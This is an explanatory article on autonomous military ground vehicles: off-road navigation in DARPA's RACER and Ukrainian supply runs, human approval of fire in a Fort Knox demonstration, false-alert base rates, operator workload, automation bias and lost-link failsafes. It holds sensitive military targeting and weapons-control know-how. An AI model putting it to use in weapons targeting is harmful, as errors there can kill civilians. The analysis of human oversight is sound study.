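The software still has to turn the route into steering and throttle commands. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes a full-size light military vehicle that used model predictive control to do this. The software uses a model of the vehicle to predict where different series of steering commands would take it over the next few moments. It applies the start of the best series, then repeats the calculation with new data. A simpler controller compares the actual speed with the desired speed and adjusts the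 throttle. The vehicle drove off-road at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) with a safety driver aboard. It had satellite positioning and a terrain model made beforehand, so the experiment tested control but not sensing.

When the sensors find something that is missing from the cost map, the software updates the map and searches for a route again. A fallen tree may require only a short detour, while a drone's report of a new enemy position may change the rest of the route.

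Replanning can fail by leading a vehicle onto ground that could wreck it, which can end a mission in seconds, or into a dead end, which delays the vehicle and is also dangerous near the front. Tests count human interventions to capture both kinds of failure. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a converted all-terrain vehicle was sent to goals 160 to 350 metres away that it could not reach in a straight line or just by following a trail. A person intervened if the vehicle was about to enter ground that could wreck it or had committed to a route from which it would have to double back.

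### Why open ground is harder than a road

Drivers can rely on roads to have rules, markings and enough width for a car, says David Roberts, UK chief executive of the robot maker ARX Robotics, in *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan, Medan Perang Hadirkan Tantangan* (2026), an Indonesian article based on Business Insider's reporting. Mike McGinty, who runs a British company that has sold robots to the British Army, adds that the same road will still be there tomorrow. In war, Roberts says, someone may suddenly appear in front of the vehicle or be hiding in the grass. In open country, a dark line on the ground might be a hole, a log, a burn mark, a shadow or a person.

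Ditches are hard to detect because they often show up only as missing data. A low sensor can detect the near edge and perhaps the far bank, but not the bottom. Hudson and colleagues used navigation software built for such "negative obstacles", but their tracked robots could still cross more rough ground than the software could recognise as crossable. Such caution protects the vehicle but reduces its mobility.

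Vegetation causes the opposite problem because it can look solid when it is not. Laser pulses bounce off tall grass as well as rock. To cross a meadow, a vehicle must drive through grass that its lidar detects, even though the grass may hide a tree stump that the vehicle could hit. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) describes a vehicle that has to decide quickly with limited information as it drives through high grass and avoids trees and ditches.

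Overland AI, a company that grew out of RACER research, demonstrated software that drove a loaded six-wheeled vehicle over rough ground. Chip.pl's *Sześć kół, wojskowe rakiety i ani jednego kierowcy* (2026) notes that a camera can detect a puddle but not the depth of the mud, and that a heavy load changes how the vehicle behaves in mud. The company did not disclose the weight of the load, the length of the route, the location or whether a safety operator stood by, so the demonstration is hard to compare with others.

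The enemy also makes autonomous driving difficult, and this may matter most to crews. The American company Forterra (2026) announced in July that it had sent 105 "autonomous" Lancer vehicles to Ukraine, where they had covered more than 2,500 miles in over 1,100 missions, but it did not say how much of that distance the software drove. The Next Web's *Over 100 US-built autonomous ATVs have been fighting in Ukraine* (2026) reports that soldiers mainly drove the vehicles remotely in combat zones, because the software could not recognise an unexpected enemy and react. Some Lancers also got stuck in mud, where Russian forces could target them. The vehicles were still popular, and by October they had completed 1,500 missions, according to Defense Daily's *Lancer Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Demand in Ukraine*. Their success is weak evidence for autonomous driving, though it is good evidence for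 the value of a sturdy vehicle with a large payload.

### What RACER achieved

RACER, which began in 2021, is the best-documented attempt to drive military vehicles autonomously across unmapped ground. DARPA gave competing teams identical two-ton vehicles with the same sensors and computers, so differences in performance came mainly from the software. Its aim was to drive off-road at least as fast as a person. The programme ran eight numbered experiments, and DARPA published useful figures for three of the first four:

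| Experiment | Place | Autonomous runs | Length of each run | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (March–April 2022) | Fort Irwin, California | More than 40 | About 2 miles | Just under 20 mph |
| 3 (March 2023) | Fort Irwin, California | More than 55 | About 4 to 11 miles | 25 mph |
| 4 (late 2023) | Military training areas in Texas | More than 30 | 3 to 10 miles | 30 mph |

The second experiment, at Camp Roberts in California in September 2022, added steeper hills and slippery slopes. The third experiment was the first with nobody aboard, although a safety operator followed in a chase vehicle.

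In the third experiment, the vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, according to Army Technology. If that is total driving time, they averaged 10 mph, well under half their top speed.

The fourth experiment is the most informative. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the teams had never driven in the area or seen sensor data from it, and got no practice before the official courses. Their vehicles still completed more than 150 miles with nobody aboard, past trees, blocked ditches and creek crossings, and did equally well at night. A 12-ton tracked vehicle also drove more than 30 miles, but its software had an easier job because it was following a route, mainly to test its basic controls and collect data.

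RACER moved from test courses to Army exercises in autumn 2025. At Fort Hood, Texas, in October, the 36th Engineer Brigade paired the 12-ton vehicle with a rocket-launched line charge that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment played the enemy in a live exercise at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin and used the smaller vehicles for long-range reconnaissance. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) says the vehicles navigated complex terrain without human intervention in the autumn tests, and quotes a sergeant who was pleased with them.

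Exercises against live opponents test usefulness harder than an empty course does, but the November trial shows less than the Texas experiment about how the software copes with unfamiliar ground, because RACER's teams had already tested at Fort Irwin in 2022 and 2023. DARPA says engineers can now retrain the software for a new environment in a day instead of weeks. It attributes this to software that predicts what lies beyond the sensors' view, as a driver at the crest of a hill expects the road to continue. Such predictions are less reliable near a front line, where a shell or a digger can change the ground overnight.

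DARPA's announcements of these experiments and of the autumn 2025 trials leave out several numbers that a buyer would want. They give no count of human interventions, although DARPA (2023) made fewer interventions an aim of the second phase, and no times for human drivers on the same courses. For the autumn trials, DARPA also gave no distances or speeds. Stuart Young, the programme's manager, mentioned 12 to 15 kilometres, but he was describing how far human scouts go into enemy territory. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the Fort Knox trial, which used RACER vehicles, says they drive off-road at least as fast as any human could. That closely matches the programme's original goal, but without comparative times it is hard to tell whether the vehicles have met it.

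### The 20-kilometre drive in Ukraine

The Ukrainian National Guard's autonomous drive took place in a war, but the software already had a model of the ground. The Lava regiment of the Guard's Khartiia corps announced the drive in late October 2026. The regiment was delivering supplies in the Kharkiv sector. One robot had scanned the route with lidar, and a second followed the resulting model, using cameras to recognise the road, its edges and any obstacles. An operator could adjust the route and set the speed for each section.

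The software drove 93 percent of the 20 kilometres, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres, according to Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*. UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission under AI* also mentioned the stretch driven by the operator. Later accounts by UA.News and UNIAN left it out and wrongly described nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. The regiment did not explain why the operator took over. The result would be considerably less impressive if the software failed at a difficult spot than if the crew had always planned to drive that stretch.

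The scan lets the robot find its position by comparing its surroundings with the stored model, and the crew knows that another vehicle has already got through. The cameras mainly have to detect what has changed. This suits supply runs, which repeat the same tracks, but somebody has to get the scanning robot along the route first. RACER's vehicles in Texas had no such model and had to assess new ground as they reached it, though they were not under fire.

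The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore disputes the regiment's claim to a world first. It says that robots with its AI KIT navigation module carried out the first such operation with the Achilles brigade in late August 2026, on a route that took 17 hours. According to LB.ua, the company did not disclose the brigade's mission until the end of November, for security reasons. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that in an interview published on 11 November, Tencore had called its summer mission only "maybe" the world's first and had not named a unit.

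Tencore's mission appears to have the earlier date, but there is less evidence for it. Press accounts give its duration but not its distance or how much of the route the software drove. An operator from the brigade said the module helped on stretches with difficult ground or an unstable link, which could mean that people drove much of the rest. Both claims are also uncertain because the Lancers had been in Ukraine since October 2025, and soldiers drove them "mainly", not always, by remote control. If even one Lancer completed a supply run by itself before August, neither Ukrainian unit was first. Khartiia's drive is better described as the first combat mission of its kind with a published figure for the software's share of the driving, at least among these three.

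AI KIT also falls between following a scanned route and driving across open country. According to UNIAN, it looks for existing roads or ruts left by other vehicles and judges whether the robot can get through. LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026) reports that Tencore had supplied more than 20 sets to military units by November and was preparing 210 more. In December the company made the module standard on its new TerMIT 2.0 robots, according to LB.ua's *Tencore інтегрує модулі AI KIT у базову комплектацію всіх нових НРК TerMIT* (2026). Tencore promotes AI KIT as a way to continue a mission after losing both the link and navigation coordinates, but its engineers are still working on fully autonomous driving without GPS.

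### What a movement order can leave unsaid

In late 2026, a movement order doesn't need to specify steering, moment-to-moment speed or how to get round an ordinary rock or tree. With the best software, it doesn't need to specify the route either, as the Texas experiment showed over distances of up to 10 miles. Orders to the vehicles that Ukrainian units use in combat usually must include the route, because these vehicles need a scanned route, a set track or ruts to follow. They also need an operator ready to take over.

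Every movement order must include a destination. Someone also has to set the time limit, the acceptable risk and any areas to avoid, but an army can store these as standing settings to keep the order short. Software that translates spoken orders may make the settings easier to change. For now, a person has to keep the robot away from suspected minefields, because Tencore is still training AI KIT to estimate whether an object on the route might be a mine.

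Roberts expects that, within one to two years, operators will be able to give a vehicle a mission's goal without controlling each movement, but says that no company has yet deployed this operationally. Even then, a route planner would not detect that a journey no longer serves its purpose. If the enemy has taken the village at the grid reference, a planner that uses only the costs above will still look for the lowest-cost route there, whereas a human driver who learns this will stop and ask what to do.

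## Finding a target and ordering fire

Software that drives a vehicle can also search for targets along the way, leaving a person to decide only whether to take each shot. The US military demonstrated this at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 with four vehicles from DARPA's RACER off-road programme.

### The Fort Knox demonstration, step by step

Eric Pilgrim described the exercise in an article for the Army's website on 22 October, which OKdiario retells at length. The exercise began with a warning of a simulated threat, drawn from satellite images. An operator used the warning to give the four vehicles a mission. To set the route, the operator only had to mark a grid over a corridor that the vehicles could cross. The vehicles then scanned the ground with their own sensors.

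One vehicle went ahead along a track, searching for targets, while the other three waited. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders. The operator received a cropped image of each detection and chose how to respond. Two more vehicles moved up to give cover, and a simulated rocket hit a target on a hill about 275 metres away. The last vehicle came forward as the first reached the crest.

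Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that movement, detection and tracking were autonomous, but that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", according to Tom's Hardware.

Press accounts differ on the suspicious object and on who requested the exercise. *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, a Romanian article from Digi24 based on Business Insider's reporting, describes the object as a closed box with a drone inside. In the Army's version, the lead vehicle was carrying that box, and the drone could fly ahead to look or to attack. Tom's Hardware attributes the request to European allies. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) attributes it to US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, which wanted to know whether such vehicles could find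 the enemy ahead of its troops.

More importantly, the accounts also differ on what the operator was approving. Campbell and Slayton write that the operator could decide whether to launch an explosive drone, while Digi24 describes a decision to fire a simulated rocket. A rocket covers 275 metres in a second or two, so approval is final, whereas a drone takes longer to arrive and someone may still be able to call it off. OKdiario doesn't say which vehicle fired the rocket, or whether the rocket's target was the object the lead vehicle had stopped for.

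This was the first test of the whole chain, from satellite image to vehicles on the ground. The team had previously tested parts of the system at the companies' own sites. About two dozen military and government visitors watched. The demonstration is good evidence that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence of how often they would be right, because the organisers had placed the threat for the system to find and the Army published no hits, misses or response times. DARPA plans another test in December to get soldiers' opinions.

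### The fire command as an explicit order

The US Army's *Direct Fire Engagement Process* (2015), a training circular, divides an engagement into five steps: detect, identify, decide, engage and assess. (Direct fire is fire at a target the shooter can see.) At Fort Knox, the vehicles detected possible targets and a person made the decision. They shared the identification, since the software marked a possible target and the operator had to work out what it was from a small picture.

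In a crewed vehicle, the commander passes on the decision as a fire command, a short spoken order whose parts follow a fixed sequence. Crews leave out parts they don't need. The table applies the sequence to an invented order for an unmanned vehicle.

| Part | Example | What the machine can supply or check | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | "Vehicle two" | Whether that vehicle is ready | Which vehicle, if any, should give away its position by firing |
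| Weapon or ammunition | "Machine gun" | Whether the weapon is loaded and in range | Whether it suits the target and the surroundings |
| Target description | "Armoured car by the barn" | Which tracked object fits the description | Whether the object is an enemy, and who else is near it |
| Direction | "Left of the track" | The bearing | What lies beyond the target |
| Range | "300 metres" | The measured distance | Whether friendly troops or civilians are too close |
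| Execution | "Fire" | Whether the order came from an authorised person | Whether to fire now, wait or leave the target alone |

This form suits a machine because each part has only a few possible values, which the software can check. If the operator names a weapon that the vehicle isn't carrying, the software can reject the order. An operator could realistically make that mistake with RACER vehicles, since soldiers could mount machine guns, drones or rockets on them, according to a technician at Fort Knox. The form also leaves out the commander's reason for wanting the armoured car destroyed, which neither a gunner nor a machine needs in order to hit it.

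The target description is the hardest part for software. "Armoured car by the barn" is clear only if there is one barn and one armoured car. An operator can avoid the problem by selecting a detection on the screen, which ties the order to one object the vehicle is already tracking.

As a safeguard, a tank gunner replies "Identified" after finding the target in the sight, or reports that the target isn't there. When the gunner replies "Identified", two people have looked at the same object through good optics. In the arrangement at Fort Knox, the software finds the object and supplies its position, and the person may add little more than the last word of the command. That person gives an order in the same form as a tank commander's, but may know much less about the target.

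### Why most alerts can be false

How much the operator should trust an alert depends partly on the base rate, the share of objects in the search area that are real targets. Suppose detection software examines 1,000 objects, including rocks, sheds, wrecks and parked tractors, and 10 are real targets. The software flags 90 percent of the targets and mistakenly flags 2 percent of the other objects.

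The software detects 90 percent of the targets, so it gives 9 true alerts. It also gives false alarms on 2 percent of the other 990 objects, which is about 20. The operator sees about 29 alerts, and only 31 percent of them are real, even though the detection and false alarm rates sound good.

In general, if $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $p$ the base rate, the chance that an alert is real is

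$$P(\text{target}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{d\,p}{d\,p+f(1-p)}$$

With the same detector, the answer changes greatly with the number of real targets:

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |

A developer could therefore test software on a range crowded with dummy tanks, truthfully report that most of the alerts were correct, and sell it to an army that would find most of the alerts wrong in a sector with few tanks.

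The satellite tip at Fort Knox helps with this problem. Sending the vehicles to a place where someone has already seen something suspicious raises the base rate of real targets, so a larger share of their alerts should be real. But the tip and the alert may both be wrong for the same reason. A burnt-out tank looks like a working one both from above and from the track, and an operator who receives both reports may treat them as independent confirmation.

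Developers can also set the software to give fewer alerts. Suppose a stricter setting detects 70 percent of real targets and raises false alarms on 0.5 percent of other objects. The operator now sees 7 true alerts and about 5 false ones, which is easier to work with, but the software misses three targets instead of one. The operator can't correct those misses, because they don't receive pictures of objects the software didn't flag.

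The operator's accuracy determines how many false alerts lead to shots. The first setting produces 9 true alerts and 20 false ones. If the operator approves all the true alerts and one in ten of the false ones, the vehicles fire on 9 real targets and 2 other objects. If the operator instead approves half the false alerts, the vehicles fire on 9 real targets and 10 other objects.

### How many alerts one person can review

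Suppose that each of four vehicles sends two alerts a minute, and that a person needs 10 seconds to examine each. The work arriving every minute is

$$4\times 2\times 10=80\ \text{seconds}$$

If eight alerts arrive each minute and each takes 10 seconds to check, one operator can clear only six, so the backlog grows by two a minute. After ten minutes, the backlog is 20 alerts, and a new one will wait 200 seconds to be checked. A vehicle moving at 36 km/h could travel two kilometres in that time. If the robot stops at each detection, as the lead vehicle did at Fort Knox, it may sit on an exposed slope for more than three minutes.

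Removing one vehicle isn't enough. The remaining three create exactly 60 seconds of work a minute, which the operator could manage only if alerts arrived at even intervals. Real alerts would come in bunches, and an operator with no spare time would never catch up after the first bunch. With two vehicles, the operator is busy for 40 seconds of each minute. If alerts arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 10 seconds, so an alert takes 20 seconds on average from arrival to decision.

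An operator's workload depends more on the number of alerts than on the number of vehicles. If each vehicle sent one alert every five minutes and each alert took ten seconds to review, four vehicles would create only 8 seconds of work a minute, and one person could in principle review alerts from more than twenty. A claim that one person can run a certain number of armed vehicles therefore means little without an alert rate and a review time. Better software could reduce both, for instance by merging alerts when two vehicles detect the same wreck.

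Armies have been trying for years to use fewer operators per vehicle. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, the US Army used two crewed control vehicles to manoeuvre four robotic ones converted from old armoured carriers, according to Janes. Osborn's *Soldier-Controlled Autonomous Robots Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes four vehicles of the same type that scouted, called for artillery or mortar fire and attacked when people behind cover directed them to. People were therefore already deciding when robotic vehicles should fire before RACER's software existed.

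A newer Pentagon programme, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, aims to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department launched it in January 2026 as a challenge to industry and promises a lower workload for operators. The announcement describes software for assigning tasks to vehicles and tracking them, which is probably easier to do for many vehicles at once than examining an unclear image before firing. The Fort Knox accounts don't establish a ratio of operators to vehicles either. A photograph caption in Campbell and Slayton's article describes one operator supervising four vehicles, but OKdiario reports that several operators watched the vehicles' movements and communications from a room.

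The best recent evidence on workload comes from a US Army Research Laboratory study dated 30 September 2026, which Military Times describes. For two weeks, 13 soldiers ran a simulated formation against a human-controlled enemy force. The formation had one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a future Army aircraft and a shared supply of "launched effects", small drones that aircraft or vehicles release. The soldiers adapted quickly, found effective ways to coordinate and reported that their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

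That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that one person could handle the alerts from four armed vehicles. The formation had 13 people and only two ground robots, though some of the people were presumably busy with the aircraft and the drones. The study was also a simulation, so nobody was tired from a night under shelling. It measured workload by how hard the soldiers felt they were working. Their answers could stay the same because the software was helping, or because they had begun to approve its suggestions with less checking. Military Times gives no error rates that would distinguish the two. It also mentions another study by the laboratory, on reconnaissance, that listed trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and mental load as needing further research.

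Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired soldiers, argue that a brigade can't use autonomous vehicles in large numbers if each one needs a soldier's continuous control. They expect soldiers to move from operating single systems to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole autonomous formations. They are plainly right about driving, but the work of reviewing targets is harder to reduce, because more vehicles searching more ground will usually produce more alerts.

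### Automation bias

An overloaded operator can keep up by spending less time on each alert, most easily by accepting the machine's suggestion. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such suggestions automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they monitored several gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid, usually but not always right, that pointed out events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

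The missed events matter as much for an armed vehicle as the bad recommendations. An operator who relies on alerts has little reason to search the rest of the video, and so may overlook something the software has not marked, such as a hidden gun or a family in a doorway.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to an order to fire in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, 558 participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again, unmarked, and had to decide whether to fire a missile or withdraw. A robot then gave its advice, and they could change their decision. The advice was random, and participants had been warned that it could be wrong. When the robot disagreed with them, they still reversed their decision in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and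 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

The participants weren't trained soldiers, and the task was deliberately hard. People who are unsure of what they saw have good reason to consider advice that might be more accurate than their own judgement. But an operator looking at a blurred picture of something 300 metres away is also unsure, and has even more reason to assume that the software has information they lack.

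Experience with AI may reduce automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered some of them a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting than no course would. However, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

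People can also make the opposite error and miss real targets. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Similarly, an operator who has just rejected forty alerts that showed rocks may reject one that shows a gun. Operators are probably more likely to approve alerts without looking when the software is nearly always right, and to dismiss them when it is nearly always wrong.

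### When confirmation is a real decision

An operator who presses "approve" has formally confirmed the shot, even without thinking about it. The confirmation is a decision only if the operator is able to reach a different conclusion, which requires time and some information independent of the software's output.

An operator who sees only a cropped image of a target has little basis for disagreeing with the software that suggested it, and is mostly judging whether the suggestion looks plausible. A crop is quick to send over a poor link and directs attention to the right spot, but it leaves out the surroundings. A man with a long object on his shoulder could be carrying a rocket launcher or a length of pipe, and the operator might be able to tell which by seeing the half-built house ten metres to his left. Operators can check the suggestion if they can open the full picture, look at the last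 half-minute of video or send a drone for another angle.

The consequences of refusing a target also affect an operator's decisions. If a refusal requires a written explanation and an approval requires one click, or if a commander counts targets engaged per hour, operators will learn that approving is easier.

Human review of targets can become cursory, according to reporting on Israel's war in Gaza. In *'Lavender'* (2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine cited intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system of that name had marked for attack, mainly to check that the target was male. They said this continued even though the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. The system used databases rather than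 a vehicle's camera, but if the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every target and still caught almost none of the system's mistakes.

Twenty seconds can be enough to confirm a target, such as a tank in an open field with its gun pointing at the camera. How often operators refuse is a better test of the confirmation step than how much time they have. In the example with 29 alerts, only 9 are real, so an operator who approves 25 of them is approving at least 16 false ones. An army can also test operators directly during training by inserting pictures with known answers, such as tractors, into the stream, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If operators approve most of the tractors, the confirmation step is a formality in that unit, however strictly the rules require it.

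### Changes between approval and shot

The picture an operator uses to approve a target is already old. With two vehicles and the review load above, an alert waits 10 seconds on average and takes another 10 to examine. If sending the order and aiming take two more seconds, the shot comes 22 seconds after the picture. In that time a person can walk about 30 metres, far enough to leave a trench and enter a house, and a vehicle at 36 km/h can travel 220 metres.

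Movement is the easiest change for software to deal with, because the vehicle keeps tracking the target while it waits. But the tracker can switch to a different object. For example, if two people pass behind a wall and one comes out, the software may assign the target's track to the wrong person and treat the approval to fire as covering them. Since an order to fire covers one identified target, the safest rule is for the approval to lapse whenever the track breaks, and for the operator to look again.

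Civilians who arrive near the target are harder to account for. Software can pause when it detects a new person, but only if that person is in view, and it cannot easily tell a civilian from another soldier. If it pauses for every new person, an enemy can move troops freely in front of it.

Surrender is probably the hardest case, because people surrender in many ways. In the Kharkiv region in 2025, the operators of the explosive vehicles could recognise the Russian soldiers' cardboard sign as an offer of surrender. If someone had approved all the vehicles' attacks at the start and left the rest to software, the outcome would have depended on whether the developers had designed it to recognise such a sign.

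An army can reduce these risks by making approvals expire after a few seconds, showing the operator live video at the moment of firing, or letting the weapon fire only while the operator holds down a control. All three shorten the time between the operator's last look at the target and the shot, but they need a working link at that moment. If the link fails before approval, a vehicle that needs a human only to order fire may not fire at all.

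When a weapon flies for a while before it strikes, the question of whether to attack comes up again after launch. With the explosive drone that Campbell and Slayton describe, the operator's approval could cover the launch, the final dive or both. If it covers only the launch and the flight takes a minute, the operator has approved an attack on whatever the drone finds there a minute later.

### The time that confirmation costs

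Critics argue that if weapons must wait for human approval, an enemy whose weapons don't wait can act first. The 2020 Breaking Defense article *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reports that in experiments by DARPA and the Army, soldiers who tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots reacted more slowly and limited their own tactics.

In Kenya in November 2026, the British Army connected two Gereon ground robots to ASGARD, its AI-supported targeting network. The robots watched approaches and supply routes ahead of the troops and sent the network what they detected. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* repeats a claim by the robots' manufacturer, ARX Robotics, that this made the cycle of detecting a target, deciding and striking ten times faster. Chip.pl's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie*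 (2026) points out that the company gave no method, no before-and-after times, and no account of which steps the AI carried out.

Even if the claim is right, the human decision may not be what slows armies down. Suppose a cycle takes 10 minutes, including 10 seconds for a person to confirm the target, and better connections cut the total to one minute without changing the confirmation time. Removing the person would save another 10 seconds, but it would turn every false alert into a shot. Confirmation would still have grown from under 2 percent of the cycle to about 17 percent, so the pressure to remove it will grow as everything else gets faster.

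The soldiers' micromanagement is also a weaker argument against requiring an order to fire than against remote operation, because an operator who only has to order fire is already free from steering and searching. A 20-second delay rarely matters much against a dug-in gun or a parked vehicle, and firing at the wrong object also wastes time and reveals where the robot is.

Defence against drones leaves less time for review. An attack drone flying at 30 metres a second and first detected at 300 metres arrives in 10 seconds, as long as the operator's review takes in the example. If several drones attack together, an operator could not examine each one for 10 seconds. Even so, the counter-drone turret at Fort Bragg needed a person's authorisation to fire. The turret tracks small drones by sound and sight, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable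 Systems for Today’s Battlefield*.

The argument for firing without a person confirming each target is therefore strongest for incoming drones, which have nobody aboard and are hard to mistake for civilians, although a falling drone or stray gunfire can still kill people below. The argument is much weaker for an unmanned vehicle that searches for people and vehicles on the ground, because it may mistake a tractor with a driver for a target.

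## What the vehicle does when the link is lost

Terrain, weather, jamming or a cut cable can keep orders to fire or to stop from reaching the vehicle, so designers have to decide in advance what it will do without an operator. They need one rule for its movement and another for its weapon.

### How the vehicle detects a lost link

The vehicle's software can detect only that signals have stopped arriving. The operator's controller therefore sends a short signal at regular intervals, even when the operator has no command to give, and each signal restarts a timer on the vehicle. If the timer runs out, the software treats the link as lost and starts a programmed response.

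A short time limit causes false alarms. If the controller sends five signals a second and interference destroys one in five at random, a vehicle with a one-second limit will miss five signals in a row, and wrongly treat the link as lost, about five times an hour. A two-second limit would cause a false alarm about once in 680 hours. Real interference comes in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than these figures, but the longer limit still prevents many of them.

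A longer time limit lets the vehicle travel farther with nobody able to stop it. At 20 km/h, it covers 11 metres in two seconds. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from an unmanned aircraft's manual, gives a default limit of 60 seconds, after which the aircraft returns. A ground vehicle at 20 km/h would cover 333 metres in that time, though the limit may be reasonable for an aircraft in an empty sky.

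The timer can also miss a failure. Some American UGVs used one radio for video and another for control, according to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *UGV Interoperability Profile (IOP) Communications Profile* (2011). If only the video fails, control signals keep restarting the timer, and the vehicle keeps responding to an operator who can't see where it is going.

### Stop, go back or carry on

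JAUS, a set of standard messages for unmanned vehicles, includes one that sets the response to a lost link. According to OpenJAUS's *SetCommsLostPolicy*, the controller uses this message to set the time limit in whole seconds and choose one of four responses: stop, go back along the route, move to a set position or continue the mission. The controller also sets how many seconds of renewed contact count as a restored link, which prevents an intermittent signal from repeatedly switching the response on and off.

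Stopping is the simplest response because it needs no map, and people nearby can easily predict it. Near the front, however, it leaves the vehicle exposed, perhaps in the dip that blocked the signal, and the vehicle may block a narrow track. Soldiers may also have to recover it, as they do when a robot gets stuck in mud or its battery goes flat. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* reports that Ukrainian soldiers have to walk several kilometres to recover such robots, under threat from attack drones.

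Going back takes the vehicle over ground it has already crossed, towards a place where the link worked. The controller can limit the distance, so the vehicle may reverse only a short way. But the supplies don't arrive, the enemy can predict the route, and anyone following the vehicle is in its path. Going back can also make a mission impossible when the link is poor. On the Ukrainian casualty run where the connection dropped every five metres, a vehicle that reversed ten metres each time would never have arrived.

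A rally point is a position chosen in advance, perhaps behind cover or near a repair team. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2023) recommends letting operators set alternative recovery points before or during a mission. Once the link fails, the operator can't change the point, even if enemy troops have reached it or friendly troops have parked there. The vehicle also has to work out its position, which is harder if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation too. The JAUS message can set a maximum distance, after which the vehicle stops, but a setting of zero removes the limit.

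A vehicle that continues after the link is lost is the most likely to complete its mission, especially on a route that the army has already scanned. Continuing may also be the most dangerous response for people nearby, because nobody can stop the vehicle if its sensors miss someone on the track. Emesent, which makes mapping equipment for survey robots, has its robot continue to the last waypoint and return home only if it still has no contact there. A supply vehicle could do the same, giving soldiers at the far end a chance to unload it.

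A vehicle could also search for a signal. *When Good Comms Go Bad*, a paper on teams of robots, describes behaviours that move a robot uphill, into open space or towards the last known position of its nearest teammate. Hilltops and open ground may improve reception, but they also make a vehicle at the front easier to see.

### Separate rules for movement and weapon

The JAUS message sets only what the vehicle does and has no separate setting for a weapon. An armed vehicle therefore needs a second rule for its weapon, which may stay locked while the vehicle keeps driving. The table gives typical responses, though individual designs vary.

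| Class | Movement | Weapon | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Stops, or goes back if it has the software | Locked, since nobody can aim or fire it | The vehicle becomes a stationary target |
| Supervised autonomy | Continues to its destination or a rally point, then stops | Locked; any suggested targets lapse | Nobody is watching the driving |
| Fire-order-only autonomy | Keeps moving and searching within its set area | Locked; software may track targets and store pictures for later | The vehicle may find the enemy but be unable to report it or fire |

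A vehicle that carries an explosive charge into its target does not fit this division well, because its movement is part of the attack. If it keeps moving after losing its link, it may carry the charge towards people the operator would have avoided, so locking the charge does not remove all the danger.

Soldiers who recover the vehicle can't be sure that its gun is locked, because the operator can't check the lock remotely while the link is down. The Department of Defense's safety guide says that a system should move to a preset safe state after a serious failure, but that people should consider it unsafe until they can verify that state. The guide also advises loading weapons as late as possible, which would reduce the risk but is of little use once a vehicle is in position to fight.

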